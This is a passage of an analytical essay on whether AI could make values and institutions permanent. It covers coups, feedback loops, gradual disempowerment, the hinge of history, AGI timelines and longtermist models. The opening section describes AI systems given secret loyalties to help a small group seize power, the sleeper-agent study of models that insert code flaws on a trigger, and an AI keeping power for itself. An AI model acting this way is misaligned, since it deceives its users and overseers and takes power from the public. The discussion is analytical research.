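Someone could also gain that first decade of security by force. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. People who stage a coup today need many others to cooperate or at least stand aside. AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they seemed to serve their users but would help him seize power. A few people might also have sole access to AI much better than everyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

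There is some evidence that a secret loyalty could go unnoticed. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training mostly failed to remove this behaviour. But these models only had to react to a simple trigger. A system that helped carry out a coup would have to plan and act over a long period without being detected, which should be much harder.

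A coup of this kind might not leave its leader in charge. Anyone who relied on AI to defeat the army would have few loyal people to check what the AI was doing. If the AI had goals of its own, it would be in a good position to keep power for itself.

Power might also become concentrated without a coup. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make one country, or one group of allies, far more powerful than the rest, because small leads would grow. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, a 10% lead stays at 10%. But if each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, the leader will have grown a hundredfold by the time the other has grown tenfold, and will be 11 times as large. This assumes that the second country can't copy, buy or steal what the first one invents, and countries have usually managed to do all three. The assumption is more plausible if the intelligence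 explosion takes only a year or two.

MacAskill thinks the people who win such contests would probably be worse than average. He says potential global dictators are more likely to have "dark tetrad" traits, which psychologists define as narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), psychopathy and sadism. He worries, for example, that they might torture their enemies for entertainment. His essay offers little evidence for this, and its bibliography lists only two short articles on the psychology of dictators, but the underlying reasoning is stronger. If 1% of people had these traits, and they were 20 times as likely as anyone else to fight for power and win, about one winner in six would have them.

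AI could make dictatorship better or worse. Past dictators had to frighten and manipulate the people around them, and somebody who controlled the best AI systems might not need to be good at either. But he would have no colleagues who could refuse to carry out his worst orders.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that a bad ruler who lived forever would reliably become a better one. A dictator might learn what was morally right and not care, or might avoid learning it in case it changed what he wanted. He would never have to defend his views to anyone. In Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that concentrated power reduces the benefits of compromise. When many groups hold power, people with good values can bargain for what matters most to them, but a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with good values.

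### Lock-in that nobody intends

The future might also become fixed without anyone trying to fix it. A reader of MacAskill's post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues that new technology, economic growth and population change cause much of the change in people's values. After a burst of rapid progress and expansion into space, all three would slow greatly, so values and institutions would change more slowly too, even without AI police or a dictator. But slow change adds up over millions of years, and people might keep changing their minds for reasons unrelated to technology, such as philosophical arguments. A slowdown alone would make the future more predictable for a time, but wouldn't fix it permanently.

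Some researchers worry that AI is already narrowing people's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop in which language models learn opinions from their users, repeat them to other users, and then learn from those users again. In its mathematical model, users repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with some random error, and tell a single AI system what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs into an answer, which each user treats as independent evidence. Because the answer already includes the user's own earlier opinion, the user counts that opinion twice.

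Let a be the weight the AI gives to each user's reported belief, and h the weight each user gives to the AI's answer, where 1 means as much weight as they give to their own. The AI scales down each user's confidence by a and adds up the results for all n users, and then each user scales the total by h. Each round of the loop therefore multiplies the shared confidence by n × a × h. If this product is below 1, the echoed confidence dies away, and everyone eventually learns the truth from the measurements. If it is above 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially while the real evidence grows only steadily, so early random errors dominate and the group becomes certain of a false answer. In a simulation, the group moved towards the truth when the product was 0.9, and settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

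With 100 users, the group passes the threshold if the AI and the users each give the other's beliefs just over a tenth of full weight. But the result depends on how trust changes with the number of users. If the AI gives each of a million users a millionth of full weight, those weights add up to 1, and lock-in happens only if users trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups get larger. Their theorem also shows only that a group past the threshold misses the exact truth, and the error could be small.

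A later simulation used conversations instead of equations. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority, which read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the others then updated their views. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. In one run, the group began split over whether people would remember the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was on the same side. But the simulated people received no new evidence and talked only to the authority. They were also language models following instructions about how much to trust it, so the result may reflect GPT-4.1 Nano's behaviour more than people's.

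Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how closely related two randomly chosen ideas were. They focused on ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the diversity of these ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The main measure of diversity turned downward on each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model.

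These downward turns are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because most other influences change gradually and wouldn't alter the trend on those exact dates. But new versions differ from old ones in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People's questions to a chatbot may also be a poor guide to their beliefs.

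Even a strong loop would last only while people kept trusting the same models and developers kept training them on users' opinions. It seems unlikely to preserve anything for a million years by itself, but it could still matter if it shaped the values people held when someone found a way to make values permanent.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could permanently lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can function without human work. Workers have received about 60% of US income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because their work is useful.

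If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. A government that taxed AI companies' profits instead of workers' wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the process. People might live comfortably for a long time while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs in a rich world. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible". In the past, societies that failed to support their people eventually collapsed because they depended on those people, but an automated society wouldn't depend on them.

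The weakest step is the one from losing jobs to losing control. People could still own the AI companies, as Christiano assumed when he argued that groups might keep their share of the world's resources. Power would then pass to the owners, which is a different danger. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee them closely. Governments can also stay accountable without depending on taxes on labour. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and remained one afterwards, though it still needed its people to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled or governments responded to the early signs, people would have more time to protect their position.

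Nobody would choose the values of the resulting society. Competition between AI systems might determine them, as in the evolutionary futures that Assadi describes.

### How much might this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, through deliberate and unintended routes combined. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds today. The variance would be expected to fall by a third if there were a one in three chance that events this century settled the outcome completely, and the odds otherwise stayed even. It would also fall by about a third if this century settled nothing for certain but moved the odds of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%. So the estimate doesn't require anyone to establish a permanent regime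 by 2100.

He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction and AI disempowering humanity, so those other causes account for more than a sixth of the total variance. This is the part that bears on trajectory change, and it has the least evidence behind it.

MacAskill supports the figure with several arguments rather than a calculation. He cites forecasts that AGI will probably arrive this century, and thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would then cause explosive technological and industrial growth. That growth would concentrate power, frighten rulers into securing their positions, extend lives and open up space for settlement. Nearly all these arguments depend on explosive growth, so most would weaken together if AI improved the economy more slowly.

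A rough calculation shows how sensitive the figure is. If there is a 90% chance of AGI this century, a 60% chance that it would then lead to growth of this kind, and a 60% chance that such growth would settle the long-run outcome, the combined chance is about 32%, close to MacAskill's estimate of one third. Keeping the chance of AGI at 90% but lowering each of the other two to 40% gives about 14%.

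## Is the period before AGI a time of rare influence?

When a country passes a bad law, the next government can usually repeal it. Lock-in would prevent that sort of correction. People born afterwards might be richer, cleverer and better informed than their ancestors, and still be unable to change what their ancestors decided. So if advanced AI makes lock-in possible, the last people to act before it happens may have more influence over the long run than anyone who comes later.

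*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019) quotes a similar argument from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis argued that if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be subject to its choices, so human power would not simply grow from one generation to the next. He imagined "one dominant age", perhaps the hundredth century AD, that would control all later ages. The argument for acting now requires that age to be much closer than Lewis supposed.

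People who act early may also have influence because so few others are working on the same problems. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed that the world was making only token efforts to prepare for very rapid progress in AI. Someone who joins ten people working out fair rules for dividing up space may well change the result, which is unlikely for someone who joins ten thousand. This advantage shrinks as more people take up the work.

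### What makes a time influential

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) tried to make that claim precise enough to test. He defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. To compare two times, he suggested in a 2019 post asking whether you would rather give extra money to an altruist living at the first time or one living at the second, if they had to spend it straight away.

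How influential people are depends on what they know as well as on what is at stake. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. Someone in 1910 who foresaw Hitler's career and could have talked him out of politics would have been highly influential, even if they did nothing.

MacAskill describes two views on which the present would be exceptionally influential. The Time of Perils view, which takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before the wisdom to control that power, and that the danger will fall once humanity becomes wise enough or spreads to other planets. The Value Lock-In view holds that somebody will soon invent a technology that lets the people or machines then in control keep their values in force indefinitely.

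The Time of Perils view is about whether civilisation survives, while the Value Lock-In view is mostly about what a surviving civilisation will be like. Evidence for one may not support the other. For example, engineered pandemics might make this century extremely dangerous without making any government permanent.

### The odds against living at the hinge

MacAskill's first argument starts from the number of people who may live in the future. If settlers reached 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, and each star supported as many people as the Earth does, there would be about a trillion trillion people to come. He thinks that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Your chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times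 in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in 100 million.

Only strong evidence can overcome low odds. Statisticians measure its strength with a Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. A well-run randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for publication, has a Bayes factor of about 3. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million, roughly 3 million times as large. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be that strong.

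The comparison makes the task sound harder than it is, because the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials, each with a factor of 3, would give a combined factor of about 14 million. But the arguments for lock-in this century are not independent, since nearly all of them depend on the assumption that AI will cause explosive growth.

MacAskill also thinks we should be suspicious of reasoning that concludes we live at the most important time ever. If someone appears to shuffle a pack of cards and then deals them in perfect order, the shuffle probably wasn't genuine. Similarly, someone who reaches this conclusion about their own time has probably made a mistake. In 2019 he supposed that people in one of the past hundred centuries would have had seemingly strong evidence that theirs was the most influential. If so, such evidence can raise the odds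 by a factor of at most 100. He then put the chance that the present century is the most influential at between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt made up.

One of his examples is Li Si, an adviser who urged the ruler of Qin in the third century BC to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The Qin dynasty fell about 15 years after completing the conquest, but the unified empire it founded became the model for Chinese government for two thousand years, which supports Li Si's view that the moment was unusually important.

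### Does the starting point decide the answer?

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects that MacAskill tested the wrong claim. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that MacAskill's version assumes humanity will survive and settle the galaxy, whereas Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive. If the future population is uncertain, the starting probability has to average over the possibilities. Let N be the number of people still to be counted, in millions. The chance of being among the most influential million is

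E(1/N), and not 1/E(N)

and the two can be very different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which Mogensen takes to be 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, anyone alive has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the most influential million. Multiplying by 10% gives about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure for a settled galaxy.

This reply supports the Time of Perils view much more than the Value Lock-In view. Nearly all the extra probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, and a trajectory change requires humanity to survive. Among futures with a trillion trillion people, the starting chance is still one in a million trillion. In March 2020 MacAskill clarified that he meant to discuss this combined claim, that we live at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead.

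Ord's objection, in a comment on the 2019 post, applies to both views. He said that the choice of starting probability, or prior, does most of the work in MacAskill's argument. MacAskill spread the probability evenly across the future. Ord replied that a lock-in or an extinction can happen only once, and that an early one rules out a later one, so the probability should decline with time. A standard method for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession. If something hasn't happened in n periods, the rule gives its chance of happening in the next as

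1 / (n + 2)

Ord counted 2,000 centuries of human history without a decisive event, which implies a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that one will happen this century. But he thought it better to count lives than years. He estimated that about one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century is a much larger share of human experience, and the chance rises to about 5%. His preferred variant of the rule gives 2.5%.

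The choice of prior makes a large difference in practice. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 would raise a prior of 5% to about 14%, but a prior of 1 in 100 million to only 3 in 100 million.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. It would have given the first human being a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. The answer also depends on when the count starts, which could be the origin of our species, of farming or of industry. And if there will be exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential total only 75% under the rule, when they should total 100%.

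Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that prevent later ones if they happen early, not for contests like strength. He objected that MacAskill's prior gives extinction and permanent lock-in almost no chance of happening next century before anyone has looked at the evidence. Another commenter noted that a prior like MacAskill's would also have given a tiny chance that 10,000 years of farming would lead to the modern world. Someone else replied that Ord's prior has the opposite fault, because it implies that such changes should have come sooner.

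Ord and MacAskill were partly answering different questions. Ord's method suits the question of whether a lock-in will happen this century, which is about when something first occurs. MacAskill was comparing people, asking whether those alive now can do more good than anyone else. If a lock-in were coming that nobody alive today could affect, the answer to Ord's question could be yes and the answer to MacAskill's no. The report's main argument needs both answers to be yes, and neither prior can show whether anyone can steer the outcome.

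MacAskill accepted in his chapter that the present is unusual in important ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, where a single group can reach almost everybody else at once. The world economy has also been growing by about 3.5% a year, which cannot last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10^19 economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. If a few critical inventions will decide the future, people are more likely to make them during a brief period of rapid growth. He called this the strongest argument for the hinge of history, but thought it applied to the next few thousand years rather than the present century.

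### Will later generations be better placed?

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on priors, is that influentialness has been rising throughout history, mainly because people have learned more. He expects it to keep rising. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that the Sun went round the Earth, and he probably thought it was right to torture heretics. Someone who wanted to help the distant future would surely prefer that he had passed his money on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had developed the theory of nuclear winter, and few people had thought carefully about the ethics of creating future generations. If we will look as ignorant to our descendants as the people of 1600 look to us, we should pass our resources on too.

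Mogensen finds this surprising at first, since the past shapes the future and never the reverse. The argument works only because MacAskill's definition leaves out the good that people in the past could have done by investing, and it isn't clear what counts as investing. MacAskill includes time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists, but he treats changing the values of one's own society as direct spending, though the two seem much alike. If investing means using resources now for the sake of the distant future, then everything done to prevent a bad lock-in is investing.

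The trend may also not settle whether to spend or invest. Suppose that in 1600 a coin did one unit of good whether its owner spent or invested it, and that today it does ten either way. The good done by spending has risen tenfold, but investing was never the better choice. Mogensen concludes that the trend in the good done by spending isn't enough to show that anyone should invest.

Lock-in weakens the second argument more directly, because knowledge is useful only while there is something left to decide. Political scientists today know far more about how constitutions work than the men who wrote the US Constitution in 1787, but they can't change it with knowledge alone, because an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A complete lock-in would be much harder to undo, and later generations couldn't change what was already settled,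 however much they learned.

This reverses the trend only at the moment of lock-in. People keep learning until then, so by this argument the most influential years are the last ones in which anyone can still act, and those may not be the present ones. MacAskill's 2019 post listed several possible future hinges, including the founding of a world government and the first settlement of other solar systems. If the decisive event is two centuries away, someone alive today is in much the same position as the European of 1600, who would have done better to pass his money on.

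### How MacAskill changed his mind

By 2025 MacAskill had largely abandoned his scepticism. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and that hard-to-reverse decisions would come in quick succession.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that human-level AI might arrive within three to five years, and he reorganised his research around that possibility.

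He gave two reasons for the change. The first was about how to make predictions. In 2019 he had relied on what forecasters call the outside view, which means assuming that broad trends will continue and being sceptical of claims that the present is special. The alternative, the inside view, means reasoning from the mechanisms at work. He had since compared the two informally and thought the inside view had done better on the spread of coronavirus in early 2020, the arrival of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

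This is weak evidence. MacAskill chose the cases himself and said he wished he had run the test more formally. All four cases also concern developments over months or years, and none tests whether anyone can foresee lasting effects.

His second reason was that the evidence about AI itself had improved. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill that would let AI speed up its own development. Companies were also rapidly increasing their spending on AI. Because that spending can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, he expected unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. Unlike the argument from economic growth, this evidence gives a reason to single out the present century from the next few thousand years, but only if the extra spending leads to AGI. MacAskill acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records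 of prediction, didn't share many of his views.

### When might AGI arrive?

Forecasters still disagree widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that was 80%. Together these answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, though combining medians this way is only approximate.

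The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect AGI much sooner, pays more attention to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, it would take under four years for systems to go from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

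Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could complete year-long programming tasks well before it met that standard. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

When AGI is likely to arrive matters for deciding what to work on, but the earliest date isn't automatically the one to plan for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends multiplying the probability of each scenario by the good one's work would do in it. Someone who gives a 30% chance to AGI within five years and 70% to a later date should plan for the early date only if their work would do more than 2.3 times as much good in that case. It might do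 that much more good because few people would have had time to prepare, but work on improving the quality of the future may need longer to have any effect. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects plans made for an early AGI to remain fairly useful if it comes late, and plans made for a late AGI to adapt less well.

### Spending now or investing

The economist Philip Trammell has developed the case for patient philanthropy, in which donors invest their money and give it away much later. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. If its return were one percentage point above the economy's growth rate, its share of the economy would grow about sevenfold over that time.

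In Trammell's basic model, as MacAskill explains it, the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly extra money becomes less useful, and how influential that time is. The model treats the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in separately, as a reason to discount the future. So even if a later time would be more influential with the outcome still open, a donor might do better to spend now, because extinction or lock-in could come first.

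Suppose a donor can spend money today or invest it for ten years, and that the invested money will be useless if lock-in happens before it is spent. The table shows the expected good done by waiting, assuming that spending now does 1 unit of good and that each pound is equally useful at either date.

| Growth over ten years | 10% chance of lock-in first | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
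| 1.6 times (5% a year) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 times | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 times | 90 | 50 | 10 |

At ordinary returns, a 50% chance of lock-in within the decade is enough to make spending now the better choice. At the returns in the lower rows, waiting is usually better. But if a hundred times as much money did only ten times as much good, the bottom row would match the row above it.

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation from July 2026, MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that donors who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. They argue that donors should spend most of it during the intelligence explosion rather than before, because AI workers could by then do work that charities struggle to hire people for. They also say that money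 would still be useful after AGI, because some of the most important decisions would come later.

MacAskill has changed his mind about when the hinge of history will come, but he still advises large donors to wait, now for a few years rather than centuries. He and Davidson describe the research as early-stage. The returns are the most doubtful part, since investors with a lot of money at stake apparently disagree about them.

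Manifund, a charitable grantmaker, replied in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, a draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%, mainly because many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as fast as anyone else's. It gives the example of a donor whose billion dollars would be half of all the relevant giving in 2026. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors might be giving a trillion dollars a year, and the donor's share would be 1%.

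If a donor's impact is proportional to this share, waiting makes sense only if giving during the intelligence explosion matters at least 50 times as much as giving now. But Manifund chose the numbers for illustration, and wealthy employees of AI companies may give much less than they have promised. Manifund is also a grantmaker, so it has an interest in donors giving sooner.

Its other arguments don't depend on those numbers. New organisations need years to work out what they are doing and earn people's trust, and donors need practice at giving away large sums. MacAskill likewise says the case for waiting might fail if good philanthropy depends on learning from a series of real attempts, which AI labour can't speed up. He also thinks spending now on the ability to give well later may be the best use of money, and that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

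Some large donors have already chosen to spend. A founder of Good Ventures, one of the biggest funders of work on AI risk, says in remarks published by Stanford PACS that she and her husband are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would use up their fortune.

Donors who wait also face the same problem as rulers, since their values may change before they spend the money. Forethought suggests that they could irrevocably give it to independent foundations with fixed constitutions, which would protect their present aims, including any mistakes in them. Money can also do good during an intelligence explosion only if the people who control AI still respond to it. If a small group had already used AI to seize power, even a donor whose investments had grown a hundredfold might be unable to buy anything that would change the outcome.

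## Can anyone predict which present actions would improve the outcome?

Whether donors spend now or wait, their money does lasting good only if someone can tell which projects would make the future better. A critic can accept that AI will make some institutions permanent and still doubt that anyone today can predictably affect which ones. On this view, people in the years before AGI have no special influence over the long-run future.

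### What has to be true besides lock-in

For an action to matter in the long run, the outcome has to be contingent, meaning that it depends on what people do beforehand. Somebody also has to be able to change it, and that person has to know which change would be an improvement. One formula combines these conditions:

expected gain = L × s × (2q − 1) × D

Here L is the chance that lock-in happens, and D is the difference in value between two outcomes that might become permanent. The action raises the probability of one of them by s, and q is the actor's confidence that this outcome is the better one. The actor gains D with probability q and loses it with probability 1 − q, which gives the factor 2q − 1. If the outcome isn't contingent, s is zero.

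Suppose there is a 30% chance of lock-in, a campaign would raise the probability of one outcome by one in a million if lock-in happens, and the campaigners are 60% confident that this outcome is the better of two. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.000001 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 6 in 100 million, of the difference in value between the two outcomes. At 50% confidence the gain is zero, however large that difference is, and at 40% it becomes a loss of the same size.

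Even a probability of six in 100 million could give the campaign a large expected value. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* cites estimates of the number of future lives that start at about ten trillion. If the difference between the two outcomes were worth that many lives, the campaign's expected value would be 600,000 lives.

Raising the chance of lock-in from 30% to 60% would double the gain, and so would raising the campaigners' confidence in their direction from 60% to 70%. Raising that confidence from 51% to 60% would multiply the gain by ten. So for people who are almost completely unsure which direction is better, learning a little more about which one is may be worth far more than learning when AGI will arrive.

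That confidence combines two judgements: which outcome is better, and which action would help to bring it about. If a is the confidence in the first and b the confidence in the second, and the two are independent, then

2q − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Someone might be 95% sure that permanent democracy would be better than permanent dictatorship, but only 55% sure that a particular AI law would help democracy. Their confidence that the law is an improvement is then 54.5%. People are usually less sure which actions would help than which outcomes would be better, since most can name outcomes that would clearly be terrible.

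### Events that cancel an action's effects

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2020) modelled how quickly our influence on the future fades. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. Tarsney compared two ways of spending $1 million. He estimated that giving it directly to people in extreme poverty would do as much good as 3,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on pandemic research would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

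After that, random events could cancel the difference. A war might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if humanity had died out for lack of the research, another species might evolve and build a civilisation anyway. In either case it would no longer matter whether anyone had done the research. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that the effect lasts t years is e^(−rt). For a civilisation that stays on Earth and produces value v each year, the research is worth

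p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ p × v / r

unless cancelling events are so rare that the Earth is likely to become uninhabitable first.

Tarsney set v at 6 billion healthy years per year, roughly what humanity produces today. To estimate p, he supposed that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that total, so p is 2 in 100 trillion. He calls this estimate extremely conservative. Another estimate he cites implies a p of one in 10 million for the same money.

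In his other model, civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time, so effects that last longer are worth far more. The table gives his results in years of healthy life, for comparison with the 3,000 for the cash transfers.

| Average time between cancelling events | Value of the research if civilisation stays on Earth | Value if it settles the stars |
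|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 100,000 years | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 million years | 120 | 470 billion |

The argument about AI and lock-in amounts to a claim that r, the rate of cancelling events, will fall. Deaths, rebellions and changes of mind cancel the effects of most political actions today, and AI might make all of these rare. If cancelling events went from one every thousand years to one every million, an action's value would rise by a factor of more than a hundred billion in the model with space settlement. In the model where people stay on Earth, its value would rise a thousandfold, but the action would still do only a twenty-fifth as much good as the cash transfers. So greater stability would justify the research only if the future is also very large or a million dollars can do more than Tarsney assumed.

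Tarsney later compared the research with public health programmes, which he valued at 10,000 healthy years per $1 million. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, if civilisation settles the stars, the research does more good as long as cancelling events come less often than about once every 7,400 years. If civilisation stays on Earth, they must come less often than once every 83 million years. That threshold would fall to about 170 years if $1 million could cut the near-term risk by one in ten billion and the Earth eventually supported a hundred times as much value as today.

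The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) says the model also applies to attempts to improve political institutions or moral values. Tarsney suspected in 2020 that r would be higher for these than for extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or make it themselves if nobody does now. After a lock-in they couldn't do either, but the reform has to survive until the lock-in. If a law has a 5% chance of repeal each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

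Tarsney also describes "neutral attractors", where a large civilisation in space might be very stable but drift unpredictably between good and bad values. People could then affect whether such a civilisation exists, but not how good it is. This is the washing-out objection applied to trajectory change, and defenders can answer it only if values themselves become stable.

However, drift doesn't always erase an early improvement. If society's values take random steps for better or worse with equal probability, a society that starts one step better can expect to be one step better at every later time than it would otherwise have been. This assumes that nothing, such as a shared human nature, pulls values back towards a normal level.

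### Does the case depend on tiny probabilities?

Nobody knows r, and the most stable possibilities contribute most of the expected value. Suppose cancelling events come once every thousand years, unless AI makes them a thousand times rarer, which has a 1% chance of happening. In the model with space settlement, the research would have an expected value of about 4.7 billion healthy years, almost all of it from that 1% chance. So the argument doesn't require lock-in to be likely.

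Tarsney worries that the case for longtermism may depend on improbable assumptions with a combined probability of perhaps one in a billion billion. Many people doubt that anyone should give up a certain good for such a small chance of an enormous one. With more optimistic estimates, Tarsney thinks the probability could be one in 100 million or higher. One reviewer of the paper suggested a probability as low as one in 10^1000 for two of the assumptions, very fast spacecraft and minds that use all of a star's energy, but Tarsney thought this was overconfident.

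The worry that it is fanatical to act on tiny probabilities applies less to lock-in itself if its probability is anywhere near 30%. It applies more to one person's chance of affecting lock-in. But a chance of one in a million is quite different from one in a billion billion, and people don't usually consider it fanatical to vote, even though one voter has only a tiny chance of deciding a national election.

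### Predicting across an unprecedented change

The event that makes the effects of present actions last could also make those effects harder to predict. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates how likely the world is to change so much that past trends no longer help us judge a policy. Answers from a forecasting tournament on existential risk implied a yearly chance of between 0.05% and 0.7%. At 0.2%, the chance that such a change had happened would reach 50% after about 350 years. The paper assumes 2%, partly because the tournament's questions covered only catastrophes and very rapid growth. At that rate, it would take about 35 years.

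AGI is one of the changes most likely to make the effects of present actions hard to predict. Someone who passes a law today hoping to influence a lock-in in 2050 has to predict how the law will work after AI has transformed the economy, the army and the courts. Stability after the lock-in doesn't make that prediction easier.

Forecasters also have little experience of looking that far ahead. Thorstad knows of only a few studies of forecasts made 20 to 30 years in advance, with mixed results, and none of forecasts made centuries in advance outside narrow areas of science. In a study by Philip Tetlock, political forecasters became less accurate as they looked further ahead, and their accuracy approached chance after five years, though Tarsney notes that they still did better than chance.

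Thorstad borrows a formula from economics for deciding how far to trust such a forecast. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, someone thinks a policy is as likely to do harm as good, and that the forecast contains random error. If σU is the typical size of the policy's real effect and σε the typical size of the error, the person should multiply the forecast by

1 / (1 + σε² / σU²)

If the error is usually ten times as large as the real effect, the multiplier is 1/101, so a forecast of 100 units of good should raise the estimate to only about one unit. A typical forecast of this quality would justify about 54% confidence that the policy does good rather than harm. In the campaign example, this level of confidence would cut the gain from 6 in 100 million to 2.4 in 100 million. Poor forecasts therefore greatly reduce the value of acting, but they don't make it zero unless they contain no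 information.

### Cluelessness

A driver who holds up traffic for a minute may change when some couples conceive, and therefore which children are born. Over centuries the effects could be enormous. Philosophers call our ignorance of such effects cluelessness. Thorstad reports that Hilary Greaves, who wrote an influential paper about it in 2016, didn't think cluelessness about everyday acts like this was much of a problem. The driver has no reason to think that the delay will do more good than harm, or the reverse, so the two possibilities cancel and the driver can ignore them.

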